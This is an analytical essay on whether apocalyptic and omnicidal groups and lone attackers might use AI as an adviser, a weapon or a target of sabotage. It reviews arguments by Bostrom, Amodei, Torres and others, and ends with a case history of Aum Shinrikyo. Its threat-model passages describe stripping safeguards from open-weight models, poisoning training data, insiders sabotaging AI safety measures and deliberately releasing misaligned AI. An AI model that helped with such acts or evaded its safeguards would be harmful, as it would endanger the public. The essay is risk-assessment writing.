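# Apocalyptic and omnicidal movements as possible seekers of dangerous AI

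## Who these movements are and what seeking dangerous AI would mean

A small number of religious sects, radical environmental groups and solitary individuals have wanted to bring down civilisation or kill most of humanity. So far they have fallen far short. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect that hoped to provoke an apocalyptic war, released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 and killed thirteen people. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), two American specialists in terrorism with unconventional weapons, judged in *Existential Terrorism* that the ambition of such actors has historically far exceeded their ability.

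Much of what they lacked was expertise, which AI systems now supply on demand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026), a review by more than a hundred independent experts, found that almost a billion people use such systems in daily life and that the leading ones answer doctoral-level science questions as well as subject specialists do. Would people who want the end of the world turn to AI, either for advice on other weapons or as the weapon itself? And would it make up for their incompetence?

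### Four aims

Wanting "the end of the world" can mean several things. Some people want everyone dead, and the word for them, omnicidal, has a loose sense and a strict one. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), who catalogued ways in which AI might lead to human extinction, call an event omnicidal if it kills all or almost all humans, so an omnicidal person is one who wants such an event. Torres (2016) uses a stricter sense in *Agential Risks*, a philosophical survey of who might cause a global catastrophe on purpose. Torres imagines a world in which every citizen has a doomsday button. Anyone who pressed it in order to cause extinction would have to want all other people to die and place no value on their own survival.

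Very few movements have wanted everyone to die, themselves included. Thirty-nine members of the Heaven's Gate sect killed themselves in March 1997, expecting to board a spacecraft, but they killed no one else. Sects that looked forward to mass slaughter have mostly expected to survive it. As of 2016, Torres could find no notable group that wanted both its own death and everyone else's. The philosopher R. N. Smart observed in 1958 that negative utilitarianism, the doctrine that morality is a matter of reducing suffering, seems to recommend blowing up the world. In 2023, Kallenborn and Ackerman knew of no violent group that had openly adopted the doctrine.

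The wish for a catastrophe that the right people survive is more familiar than the wish for human extinction. Apocalyptic movements expect the present world to end soon. Passive ones wait and prepare, while activist ones believe they must bring the end about. Kallenborn and Ackerman see the danger in the activist kind. Aum taught that people with great karma, or under the sect's protection, would survive. The radical environmental group R.I.S.E. wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth from a small band of enlightened revolutionaries. Such people may want nearly as many deaths as an omnicidal person does, but they need a planet that still supports life.

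Others want to destroy industrial civilisation. Ted Kaczynski, the American bomber known as the Unabomber, wanted to dismantle the technological basis of society but did not seek human extinction. A sudden collapse would kill enormous numbers of people who depend on modern farming and medicine, but as a side effect. Eco-extremism, which is violence motivated by the belief that humanity or industrial civilisation is the enemy of nature, includes both the aim of destroying industrial civilisation and the wish for everyone to die.

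Finally, some killers have no wider goal. The two students who attacked Columbine High School in Colorado in 1999 killed thirteen people, and if their propane bombs had gone off, all 488 students in the cafeteria might have died. Torres thinks the pair would have pressed a button that would kill everyone on Earth. That is a guess, since both are dead, and hating a school is different from hating humanity. Such killers, who are usually men, belong here because they might use a weapon that killed far more people than they had a grievance against, if one were available.

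These four aims could be divided differently. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres, 2023) lists killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, triggering global violence or an apocalyptic war, and causing extinction. Aum's war is an aim in itself on that list, but in the division above it is a means to a world in which the faithful survive. Who is supposed to survive limits the weapons a person can sensibly want. *Who would destroy the world?* (Torres, 2016), an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, illustrates this by pairing people with tools. Someone who wants to abolish suffering should prefer a weapon that kills everybody or nobody, since a half-successful one adds to the suffering. A follower of Kaczynski should avoid anything that would destroy the natural world along with the factories.

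Most terrorists do not want to destroy humanity, because their causes need a surviving people. The Irish Republican Army could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland by killing everyone, and Torres applies the same reasoning to the Islamic State, which wanted Muslim control of the Middle East and so needed the region to survive. But in *Agential Risks*, published four months earlier, Torres had put the Islamic State among the movements that advocate "something along the lines of omnicide", because its followers awaited a last battle in Syria and the judgement of all unbelievers. Both descriptions fit, since a movement can preach the end of the world while collecting taxes. Its prophecies alone do not show whether its apocalyptic beliefs or its political aims would determine its choice of weapons.

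### Models, weights and safeguards

The AI systems at issue are mostly language models. A language model is a computer program that has learned from an enormous body of text how to continue a piece of writing. Developers set up a network of simple calculating units and have it predict the next fragment of text in many passages, while an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between units to reduce its errors. These strengths, called weights, store what the model has learned, and anyone with the weights and good enough computers can run the model. Further training makes the model an assistant that follows instructions, and added software lets it work as an agent that can browse the web, write and run programs, and pursue a task with little supervision.

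A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. An ordinary person can use one for little or no money, so someone seeking mass destruction is far more likely to use someone else's model than to build one.

How much control a developer keeps over a model depends on how it is released. Most frontier models are closed, meaning they run only on computers the developer controls and users reach them over the internet. An open-weight model is one whose files anybody can download, run and alter. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), a study of how developers imagine the people who might misuse their models, Zhang explains that the developer of a closed model can tighten its filters, watch for suspicious use, cut off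 a customer or shut the system down. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of these things once people have copies. In June 2026 Zhang cited an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open-weight models lagged the frontier by six months to a year. Zhang added that the gap had narrowed considerably and that open-weight models already seemed to match or surpass closed ones in some domains.

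Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from helping with serious harm. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests, filter questions and answers, and monitor accounts for patterns of misuse. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies strengthened these measures on new models in 2025 because the companies could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. Bengio and colleagues also note that safeguards are easier to remove from open-weight models, which people can also use without being monitored.

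### Three ways of seeking dangerous AI

The simplest way for such a movement to use dangerous AI is as an adviser on some other weapon. The model would explain, plan, correct mistakes and answer questions that might otherwise end the project. Its value depends partly on whether it can convey tacit knowledge, the skill that comes from practice and is hard to pass on in writing, such as knowing when dough has been kneaded enough. Laboratory work requires a lot of this knowledge, which for a long time gave analysts some reassurance. They now have less reason for it, since Bengio and colleagues cite a test in which one 2025 model beat 94 per cent of the specialists at diagnosing what had gone wrong in virology procedures. Advice from a model is still some way short of practised laboratory skill, and Bengio and colleagues leave open how far material obstacles continue to hold novices back.

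Uplift measures an AI model's value as an adviser by how much better a person does a task with the model than with the internet and other ordinary sources. To estimate it, researchers give one group a model and a comparable group only a search engine, set both the same harmless stand-in task, and compare the results. As Zhang stresses, the result depends heavily on who takes part, how long they have and what they attempt. Uplift for a biology graduate therefore differs from uplift for a sect member who left school at sixteen.

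*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts the idea in a schematic formula:

$$C_{\text{effective}} = f(C_{\text{user}},\; C_{\text{AI}},\; X)$$

Here $C_{\text{user}}$ is what the person could do unaided, $C_{\text{AI}}$ is the model's ability, and $X$ is the outside resources the person and model can access between them, such as equipment, money or accounts. The formula is not based on numerical data and does not assume that help always improves the result. In it, a better model raises only one of the three terms.

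A different ambition is to make AI itself the weapon, by building or releasing a system meant to do the harm. Ackerman, interviewed in Stone's *Assessing The Risks of Existential Terrorism and AI* (2023), described two versions. Terrorists might break into an existing AI that controls nuclear weapons, or they might create a malevolent AI and order it to destroy humanity. Ackerman called the second highly speculative, because no AI could then destroy humanity on its own and nobody knew whether one that could was five years away, fifty years away, or would never come. AI has advanced a great deal since 2023, but early in 2026 Bengio and colleagues still judged that existing systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control.

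Two kinds of AI could serve this ambition. One obeys an order to kill. The other is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers or humanity would reject, and someone releases it hoping it will do as much harm as it can. A sect that expects to inherit the Earth needs an AI that obeys it, or at least one that will spare its members. Someone who wants everyone dead, themselves included, could use either kind.

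The remaining way is sabotage, which means wrecking the measures that keep AI safe so that a disaster others were preventing can happen. In Stone's interview, Ackerman gives the example of removing whatever prevents an existing AI from going rogue. He thought such acts much more plausible than a direct attack on humanity, though the danger must already exist for a saboteur to unleash it. Someone who strips the safeguards from their own copy of an open-weight model to ask about poisons is seeking an adviser, not committing sabotage, because everyone else's protections stay in place.

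An insider at an AI laboratory may be better placed to commit sabotage than a group of outsiders. *AI Integrity* (2026), a study of hidden tampering with AI systems, describes terrorists as having moderate technical ability, tight budgets and one main method of attack, which is to plant corrupted material in public data that developers use for training. Insiders have legitimate access and know the system, and the study lists ideology among their motives. It lists terrorists' motives as advancing a political agenda and gaining military advantage, and says they risk retaliation and prosecution if caught. Those risks would do little to deter someone who hoped to die in the attack.

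### Motive, capability and opportunity

Any of these harms requires someone with the motive, capability and opportunity to cause it. Professional threat assessors use much the same scheme. RAND's *Terrorism Net Assessment* judges a threat by intent, capabilities and access to targets. The *IED Clearance Good Practice Guide*, written by the Geneva demining centre GICHD for people who clear improvised bombs, uses intent, capability and opportunity. Intelligence analysts used to consider only intention and capability. *Intelligence Agencies' Threat Assessment on Terrorism-Based Threats* uses the attacks of 11 September 2001 to argue that those two alone are inadequate for assessing terrorist organisations.

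The scheme works like multiplication, so if any term is zero, the result is zero. A sect that wants to kill everyone but has no technical skill does not cause a pandemic, and neither do thousands of competent virologists who have no wish to harm anyone. When AI acts as an adviser, it mainly affects capability. Opportunity includes the materials, the workspace, the target and enough time before the police arrive. A model can help somewhat with planning for these but cannot supply them. Access to the model is also part of opportunity, so open-weight release affects it directly. The terms can also affect one another. A person who has only daydreamed about mass death might take the idea more seriously once a willing expert is available at all hours.

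When AI developers describe the people they fear, they concentrate on capability. Zhang collected every such description from the published safety policies of twelve AI companies. OpenAI writes of novices with "a basic relevant technical background", Anthropic of people with undergraduate science degrees, and xAI simply of "terrorists". Zhang proposes six attributes for describing these people consistently: technical sophistication, prior knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. All six concern means. That is reasonable for testing a model, since its answers to a biology question do not depend on why the person asked. But the attributes leave out how many people with the means also want to end the world, or would keep wanting to through months of tedious failure.

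### Why rare people matter for AI safety

A perfectly obedient AI model would be the ideal assistant for an omnicidal user, although much of the worry about AI concerns systems that do things nobody asked for. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that a system's ability to follow instructions correctly offers no protection when the instructions are harmful. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* accordingly lists among its aims keeping weapons-relevant capabilities, including those that pose pandemic-scale threats, out of the hands of novices.

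If a single hostile person with the right tool could cause a global disaster, the behavior of the average user, which is what matters for most products, would be a poor guide to the risk. If one person in a hundred million wanted the end of the world, a service with a billion users would have about ten such users, and the good conduct of the rest would not offset the danger they posed. Similarly, if one company releases the weights of a dangerous model, through malice or carelessness, its competitors' caution no longer keeps that capability out of reach.

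*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) supports the supposition with a historical series. One person with a rock might harm five people, with a bomb a hundred, with a nuclear weapon in 1945 a quarter of a million, and with a sufficiently powerful AI perhaps everyone. The series leaves out that no one person has ever made a nuclear weapon. Producing the bombs of 1945 took a state and a vast workforce, and states have guarded such weapons ever since. The destructive power one person can command has grown much less than destructive power overall. How much weight to give the rarest and worst user therefore depends on how many people, how much equipment and how much undisturbed time a catastrophe still requires once an AI has supplied the knowledge.

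## The argument that a few would-be destroyers are enough

Nobody knows how many people would end the world if they could, but the argument for worrying about them does not depend on a precise figure. The argument is that once a weapon is destructive enough and easy enough to use, a few people willing to use it are enough to end the world, and a large population will always contain a few. Philosophers made this argument before language models were available, and AI has since made it more concrete.

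### Agents and tools

By 2016 scholars of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin, had written a great deal about dangerous technologies and very little about the people who might use them. Torres tried to correct this with a thought experiment. In World A, virtually every citizen has access to many kinds of weapon that could destroy everything, while in World B there is only one such weapon and a quarter of the population has access to it. Most people would still rather live in World A if its citizens were peaceful and World B's were psychopaths.

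Torres concludes that a catastrophe requires an "agent-tool coupling", meaning someone willing to cause it and something destructive enough for them to use. Torres calls the danger from the willing side agential risk. The agents include a superintelligent machine, one that outthinks people at nearly everything, because it would choose its own actions. *Agential Risks* adds that a programmer who deliberately made the machine hostile would also be an agent. Torres also lists a varied group of people, including Marvin Heemeyer, a Colorado welder who armoured a bulldozer after years of a zoning dispute. In 2004 he knocked down one building after another in his town before shooting himself. Nobody else died. Torres asks what a man like Heemeyer would do with a grudge against civilisation as a whole.

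World A would be unsafe even if everyone in it meant well, because people could press the button by mistake. Suppose 500 people in a population of 10 billion have access to a doomsday button, and each has a 1 per cent chance per decade of pressing it accidentally. Civilisation's chance of surviving the decade would be 0.99^500, or about 0.7 per cent. The same calculation applies to people who would press it out of malice, and much of the later argument is about which numbers to use.

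### The apocalyptic residual

Most people are peaceable, but a few are violent. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the most extreme of these the "apocalyptic residual", meaning people who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He imagines a history in which anybody can make an atomic bomb out of glass, metal and a battery. Nihilists, extortionists and people who just want to see what happens destroy many cities, and governments respond by confiscating glass and raiding homes. Bostrom calls this a Type-1 vulnerability, meaning that a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, given the present limits on policing and on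 cooperation between states, the few people who would use it for mass destruction (the "apocalyptic residual") make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall in world output of more than half lasting more than a decade, so it includes outcomes far less severe than extinction.

A weapon that is harder to make can be just as dangerous if it is more destructive, and vice versa. If a team of five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small, bulky nuclear device, Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions from a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years. He names Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda as groups that sought nuclear and biological weapons and would likely have used them.

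Bostrom argues from the law of large numbers that for any action, however self-defeating, some small fraction of humanity would choose it, whether from hatred, delusion, revenge or curiosity. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would be undeterred by any threat of punishment, which comes to over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. He offers no count to support this guess, but one in a million is hardly extravagant given that people commit school shootings every year.

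He also argues that persuading such people to change their minds would reduce the risk only a little. A technology that lets an average person kill a million people may be about as likely to let them kill ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. The number of destroyers needed to ruin civilisation could therefore be anywhere from one to many thousands, with each tenfold step about equally likely. Halving the residual is a change of only $\log_{10} 2 \approx 0.3$ of a step on this scale. That removes about 10 per cent of the risk if the scale has three steps and 5 per cent if it has six, which is the range Bostrom gives.

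The astronomer Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that people can join the residual because of what they have lived through, and he proposes that totalitarian rule accounts for a significant fraction of it. His main illustration is Ye Wenjie, the astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who watches Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A fictional character is weak evidence of how large that fraction is. But the broader point is good, and it is awkward for Bostrom, whose most general remedy for Type-1 vulnerabilities is intensive surveillance of everybody. A state that policed its citizens that closely might push more people into the residual.

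### When AI supplies the ability

AI could change both how many people are able to destroy and how many want to. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort imagined catastrophes by who intended the killing: no one, a state, an institution, a few individuals or the AI itself. They put a scenario that fits more than one category under the earliest in this order. Following a principle from homicide law, they also count an attack as intentional if it was aimed at some people but ends up killing nearly everyone.

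Critch and Tsimerman's story about individuals starts with cheap AI services that simulate the real world. People commit simulated atrocities for fun and compete on leaderboards for the most shocking. They joke about exterminating humanity, and for some the joke becomes a serious wish. Critch and Tsimerman give these people four motives: to avenge past evils, to give AI a fresh start without human flaws, to end suffering, or to feel the greatest power a person could have. Several groups then rehearse a worldwide attack in simulation, fix the points where it would fail, and carry it out. Critch and Tsimerman give no probability for any of this. Their story is useful for showing what would have to change, because it depends on AI making the wish to exterminate humanity more common as well as making the attack work.

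The fullest recent version of the argument appears in Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). It relies on a simpler mechanism, in which AI does not change what anyone wants. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which sells the Claude models, begins with the computer scientist Bill Joy, who warned about 25 years earlier that new technologies would let individuals cause mass destruction without large facilities or rare materials.

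Amodei argues that few people have both the motive and the ability to kill on a large scale, and that the two may even be negatively correlated. A person able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. Few people like that want to kill strangers in huge numbers. A disturbed loner may want to, but lacks the skill. Exceptions include Ted Kaczynski, a mathematician who evaded the FBI for nearly twenty years, and Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the American anthrax attacks of 2001. Neither they nor Aum used a contagious agent, which Amodei attributes to the difficulty of making or obtaining one. He fears that "a genius in everyone's pocket" would give a virologist's ability to loners who lack a virologist's reasons to refrain. He is concerned less with single answers than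 with patient troubleshooting over weeks or months, like technical support for someone who is bad with computers.

Many known terrorists have been fairly well educated, which seems to count against the argument. Amodei replies that a high barrier would produce this pattern. If an attack takes great ability, everyone who succeeds will have it, even if most people who want to attack are incompetent. That is sound, but it also means that a record of successful attacks cannot show how many people lack only the skill. As evidence of such people, Amodei points to school shootings, which need little ability and happen often. These show that some people will kill when killing is easy, but they are much weaker evidence that the same people would spend months on laboratory work.

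Some sceptics said in 2023 that models offered nothing beyond a search engine. He replies that search engines never supplied certain key steps or the practical know-how. He answers the later objection, that models could not help with a whole project, by citing Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025, which suggested that models might already double or triple the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. Double or triple a very small chance can still be very small, so the measurements do not show how likely any particular loner is to succeed.

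The objection Amodei takes most seriously is that the people a model could help most may never bother to use it. Germs may infect the attacker, are hard to aim at particular victims, and do not suit the military fantasies that attract many violent people. Biological attacks are also slow to prepare, and disturbed people are often impatient. Amodei adds that styles of murder seem to come and go like fads. Serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common later, with no change in technology to explain the shift.

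Amodei calls all this "very flimsy protection". Motives change, and a method that appeals to nobody now may appeal to someone later. Ideologically motivated terrorists can be patient, as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 were. Even an extremely rare motive "only has to materialize once". Amodei says he would bet against attacks happening the moment they become widely possible, but he expects the danger to add up over millions of people and several years.

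### The arithmetic and its assumptions

How it adds up is a matter of simple probability. Let $N$ be the number of people with the capability and $p$ the chance, in a given year, that any one of them tries and succeeds. Each person has a chance $1 - p$ of not doing so. If they act independently, the chance that none of them does is $(1-p)^N$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^N$$

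If $p$ is one in a million, the annual chance is about 1 per cent with 10,000 capable people and about 63 per cent with a million. These values of $p$ are illustrative, and the table shows how much the result depends on them.

| People with the capability | $p$ = 1 in a million | $p$ = 1 in 10 million | $p$ = 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1 million | 63% | 9.5% | 1% |
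| 100 million | virtually 100% | over 99.9% | 63% |

Bostrom's guess of one in a million is about willingness, whereas $p$ also includes success. If one capable person in a million were willing in a given year and one in a hundred of those willing succeeded, the right-hand column would apply, and a million capable people would produce a 1 per cent annual risk.

$p$ would also change as $N$ grew. Amodei's argument implies that the newcomers would be more dangerous than the experts, because they have less to lose. Suppose $p$ is one in ten million for each of 10,000 specialists, and AI then adds a million less skilled people with a $p$ of one in a million. The risk from the specialists is about 0.1 per cent, and the risk from the newcomers is about 63 per cent. If the newcomers were also a hundred times less likely to succeed, the risk from them would drop to about 1 per cent. Much of the disagreement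 about AI and terrorism is about how far to lower $p$ for the newcomers' lack of skill.

The formula also makes Ćirković's proposal look more promising than Bostrom's 5 to 10 per cent does. With 10,000 capable people and $p$ at one in a million, halving $p$ halves the risk, from 1 per cent to 0.5. With a million people it lowers the risk from 63 per cent to 39, and with ten million it makes almost no difference. Reducing the number of would-be destroyers therefore helps most while few people have the means. Bostrom likewise thinks that screening staff could noticeably reduce the risk in the early years of a dangerous technology, when only specialists in certain laboratories can use it.

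The assumption that people act independently is the weakest one, as the fads show. Bostrom himself expects that one attack would give other people the idea. If nobody is tempted in nine years out of ten, and the chance per person is one in 100,000 in the tenth, the average is still one in a million. But with a million capable people, the chance of at least one success in a year falls from 63 per cent to about 10 per cent, and the bad year brings about ten successes. Copying therefore makes quiet years more likely and bad years much worse. A shared AI model could have the same effect, because a single failure in its safeguards would help many attackers at once.

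Capable people also fail. *Who shapes global risk*, a review of the literature on dangerous actors, describes a model by Sandberg and Nelson (2020) in which a biological attacker has to complete a series of steps, from the idea through testing and evading capture to spreading the agent worldwide. With ten steps and an even chance at each, about one attempt in a thousand would succeed. If the chance at every step rose to 80 per cent, about one in nine would. If an AI adviser raised it to 80 per cent only at the five steps that depend on knowledge, about one in a hundred would succeed. That is about ten times the original rate, but about 99 attempts in 100 would still fail. These numbers are invented for the example, and nobody has measured the real ones for an attack on that scale.

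Governments would also react to the first serious attempt, and what they learned could reduce both $p$ and $N$ the following year. Amodei doubts that this would be enough in biology, because an infection spreads by itself while vaccines and treatments have to reach huge numbers of people quickly. He favours safeguards on models, screening of orders for synthetic genes, early detection of outbreaks and faster vaccines, but regards prevention as the main protection for now. After one attack, the world may be better defended but also contain more imitators, and the formula does not show which effect would be stronger.

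### Three pathways to destroying humanity

"Success" in the formula could mean a thousand deaths or eight billion. Kallenborn and Ackerman consider only attacks that cause extinction or the global collapse of civilisation, and they find three ways terrorists could bring this about.

An existential attack causes existential harm deliberately and fairly quickly. Terrorists could attack directly with their own weapon. Of existing weapons, only engineered organisms seem even plausible for this, because they reproduce and spread on their own, but natural limits on disease and the human response to outbreaks make it hard to kill everyone. Terrorists could also attack indirectly by deceiving nuclear-armed states into fighting each other. That would require a crisis that is already tense and leaders who react as the plotters hope.

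An existential spoiler is the sabotage of any measure that holds off a disaster, such as the AI safeguards Ackerman discussed. If an asteroid were heading for the Earth, a saboteur who delayed the mission to deflect it could kill everyone without attacking people directly. The sabotage might take no unusual skill, but it works only if the danger is imminent and nobody can reschedule the defence. Terrorists who broke up a climate summit would not meet these conditions, because the summit could be held later.

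Systemic harm is a side effect of an attack. A large attack might lead governments to ban research they later need against a natural pandemic, or to divert money and attention from other dangers. Kallenborn and Ackerman also imagine a state hastily removing the safeguards from an artificial superintelligence to hunt down a terrorist group, which would need no AI of its own.

Kallenborn and Ackerman write that a superintelligence under terrorist control could take over society, make the Earth unliveable or exterminate humanity. How likely terrorists are to get one depends on what it takes to build. If it takes a massive data centre, getting one could be very hard, though a radicalised scientist with access to the data centre would be a serious danger. If it takes only a laptop and an internet connection, getting one would be much easier. Safety standards would give little protection in either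 case, because the terrorists could ignore them. Kallenborn and Ackerman put the risk at zero in 2023, but expected it to rise as soon as somebody invented a superintelligence and to keep rising as knowledge of how to copy it spread.

They judge the overall likelihood "extremely low", at least in the near to medium term, but acknowledge that their ratings are preliminary. For each pathway, they consider how much capability it takes and how far it depends on circumstances outside the terrorists' control. Pathways that take less capability tend to depend more on such circumstances. A direct attack depends less on luck but requires expertise and resources far beyond those of a typical terrorist organisation, even a state-backed one. Sabotage and systemic harm may take only modest skill, but they depend on a rare coincidence.

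Better AI would weaken the first half of this reasoning more than the second. It could lower the skill needed for a direct attack, and they list AI among the advances that might reduce the barriers considerably. AI cannot send an asteroid toward Earth, but it might create a lasting opportunity for sabotage. If a very dangerous AI existed and only its safeguards held it back, a saboteur could strike at any time while the system ran, without waiting for a rare coincidence. A shorter version of their article, the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism’s Existential Threat*, warns that pathways that are extremely unlikely now may not remain so.

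### Groups, loners and powerful institutions

Kallenborn and Ackerman accept Bostrom's starting point that, among eight billion people, a few will almost certainly want to exterminate the rest. They are reassured by the difficulty of acting alone. On any of the pathways they consider, a group has a much better chance than one person, but its members generally have to want the same thing. That requires an ideology people can share, rather than the private delusion that might motivate someone acting alone, and few ideologies could persuade a whole team to pursue global destruction. Kallenborn and Ackerman name three candidates: activist apocalyptic belief, extreme environmentalism and negative utilitarianism.

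The need for a team is a strong objection to estimating the threat by simple multiplication. If an attack takes five committed people, five misanthropes who never meet cannot carry it out. The label "apocalyptic" can also inflate the count. *Who shapes global risk* cites Meggitt (2020), who warns that the label produces false positives because groups such as the Islamic State adjust their apocalyptic rhetoric to suit their recruitment and fortunes.

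AI could weaken the objection by filling in for some of the missing colleagues. Amodei imagines individuals renting one or more AI "geniuses" that do as they are told. Such an assistant would not need to share its user's ideology, or be loyal, to keep a secret. It could replace a planner or a scientific adviser more readily than the people who handle equipment and materials, so the more of a group's work is done by hand, the less AI would widen the pool of dangerous people.

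Another objection is that focusing on sects and loners misses the larger culprits. Luke Kemp, a Cambridge researcher, argued in a 2021 article for BBC Future that a small number of powerful organisations, which he calls "agents of doom", produce most of the danger of global catastrophe. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk highlights his claim that the threats from nuclear weapons, climate change and dangerous new technologies share one source, "secretive, unchecked, power". In a later interview, included in the Burlington Gazette's *History is best told as a story of organized crime*, he names the military-industrial complex, big technology companies and the fossil fuel industry, and lists AI among their products.

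The facts about concentration favour Kemp. *Who shapes global risk* notes that two countries hold almost 90 per cent of all nuclear weapons and that very few companies can afford to build the most powerful AI models. Sandberg and Nelson's chain gives a similar result. Weak malicious actors are far more numerous, but the few strong ones are more likely to get through every step, at least until technology makes the steps much easier. Bostrom's separate Type-2a category covers technologies that give powerful actors an incentive to cause devastation. This doesn't require an apocalyptic residual, since ordinary fear of a rival may be enough.

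Amodei replies that seizing power and causing destruction work differently. To seize power, an actor has to overcome everyone else, so the strongest actors are the main concern. Weak actors, who are the most numerous, can cause destruction wherever it is much easier to cause than to prevent. He still worries more about the misuse of AI to seize power than about its misuse by small groups. His argument holds for a contagious disease but not for a nuclear arsenal, which only states possess.

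In 2023 Torres proposed combining the two approaches, arguing that humanity must deal with both kinds of agent to survive the century. With AI, the two are already hard to separate. A sect cannot train a leading model, and the companies that can seldom want to kill anyone. But these companies decide who may use their models, what the models will refuse to do and whether anyone can download them, and those decisions help determine $N$.

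## Aum Shinrikyo: the best-documented case

Most of the numbers in the argument about would-be destroyers are guesses because hardly anyone has made a serious attempt, but Aum Shinrikyo did. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau, 2001) describes it as the only group, as of 2001, that had tried to acquire and use biological agents to kill on a large scale. It had money, laboratories, university-trained scientists and five years in which the police mostly left it alone. Its chemical weapons killed 23 people, but as far as anyone knows, its biological weapons harmed nobody.

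For more than a decade, outsiders knew little about how the programmes had worked. The police had concentrated on evidence for the sarin trials. In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Bleek thinks nobody had questioned the key members in detail about the biological work. In 2008 Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, began visiting them in prison, where several were awaiting execution. His team published its findings through the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, as *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011). A corrected edition followed in December 2012, with a Japanese version, *オウム真理教* (2012).

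Danzig and colleagues list 25 interviews with six former members, along with about thirty letters and other documents. Prison visits lasted an hour at most, the prison allowed no recordings, and only two of the team spoke Japanese. Two prisoners, the doctor Tomomasa Nakagawa and the chemist Masami Tsuchiya, gave 20 of the 25 interviews, so the account relies heavily on them. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological programme, refused to talk, and Hideo Murai, who was central to the whole weapons effort, had been stabbed to death in April 1995. The team left out some technical details to avoid helping anyone repeat the work.

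### From yoga school to Armageddon

Chizuo Matsumoto, who later took the name Shoko Asahara, grew up in a poor family in southern Japan, blind in one eye and with little sight in the other. He became an acupuncturist, failed to get into university, and in 1982 paid a fine for selling herbal remedies without a licence. Two years later he opened a yoga school in Tokyo with fifteen followers, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*. A magazine photograph in which he seemed to levitate attracted many more.

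In his early sermons, Asahara preached against killing and taught that a catastrophe was coming but that 30,000 enlightened people could avert it. By the end of 1989, only 390 people had left their families to become monks or nuns. As the target became unreachable, Asahara gave up on saving the world and promised to save only Aum's members, and in the end he decided to start the catastrophe himself. Danzig and colleagues date the first of these changes to 1988, when Aum opened a commune near Mount Fuji. The World Religions and Spirituality Project puts the turn to pessimism between 1989 and 1991. Asahara also moved his predicted date for the final war from 1999 to 1997 and then to 1995.

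The violence began before outsiders put serious pressure on the group. In the autumn of 1988 a member drowned during a religious exercise. Aum was applying for legal status as a religious organisation, so its leaders burned the body and scattered the ashes in a lake. Shuji Taguchi, a friend of the dead man, knew what had happened and wanted to leave. In February 1989 senior members strangled him on Asahara's orders.

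Asahara then justified the murder by appealing to *poa*, originally a ritual to help a dead person's spirit towards a better rebirth. He extended it to killing people before they could accumulate more bad karma, so in his view the murderers had helped Taguchi. Since Aum taught that everyone outside it was going to hell, the same reasoning could excuse killing almost anyone.

In November 1989 six members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who represented the families of recruits, along with his wife and their one-year-old son. Nakagawa, who took part, had been a monk for about three months. According to one scholar, he was elated that Asahara had chosen him. Two decades later he told Danzig's team that the murders had left him nervous and depressed, and that Asahara had locked him for a month in a cell barely big enough to lie down in, where videos of sermons played day and night. When they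 asked whether any of the later violence had troubled him, he said that unfortunately it had not.

Bleek thinks these early crimes made the later ones easier, and made leaving harder for anyone who had taken part. Asahara seems to have understood this. One of the killers testified that Asahara always assigned such crimes to several people at once, so that each felt the others watching.

Asahara had already decided in 1989 to hasten Armageddon, but he had one more peaceful plan, which was to win the election due in February 1990. He reasoned that winning would give him control of Japan without an attack, and that losing would be a sign from God to go ahead with the destruction. Aum spent about $7 million and put up 25 candidates, all of whom lost. Asahara himself won 1,783 of some 500,000 votes. One of Sakamoto's killers ran off with $1.5 million, and many monks and nuns went home after seeing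 ordinary life again while campaigning.

Bleek treats this election defeat as the trigger for Aum's attempt to start the apocalypse. The defeat probably set off an existing plan, since Asahara had already asked his disciples to name the most powerful poison before the Sakamoto murders, which took place three months before the vote.

Aum intended to survive its own apocalypse. In the spring of 1990, as its leaders prepared to spray what they believed was a deadly toxin around Tokyo, Asahara told followers to escape the coming disaster by attending a three-day seminar on Ishigaki, an island in the far south of Japan. About 1,000 people came, and he told them that only those who followed him would survive. He also talked about undersea cities for the time after a third world war, an idea he took from an animated television series. In 1994 he set up a shadow government with its own ministries.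 Aum therefore belongs with the activist apocalyptic movements, and it was omnicidal only in the loose sense, if at all.

Caution probably does not explain Aum's choice of weapons. The two germs it worked on most do not normally spread from person to person, which would suit a group that expected to survive. But members also went to Congo in October 1992 to look for the Ebola virus, which does spread that way.

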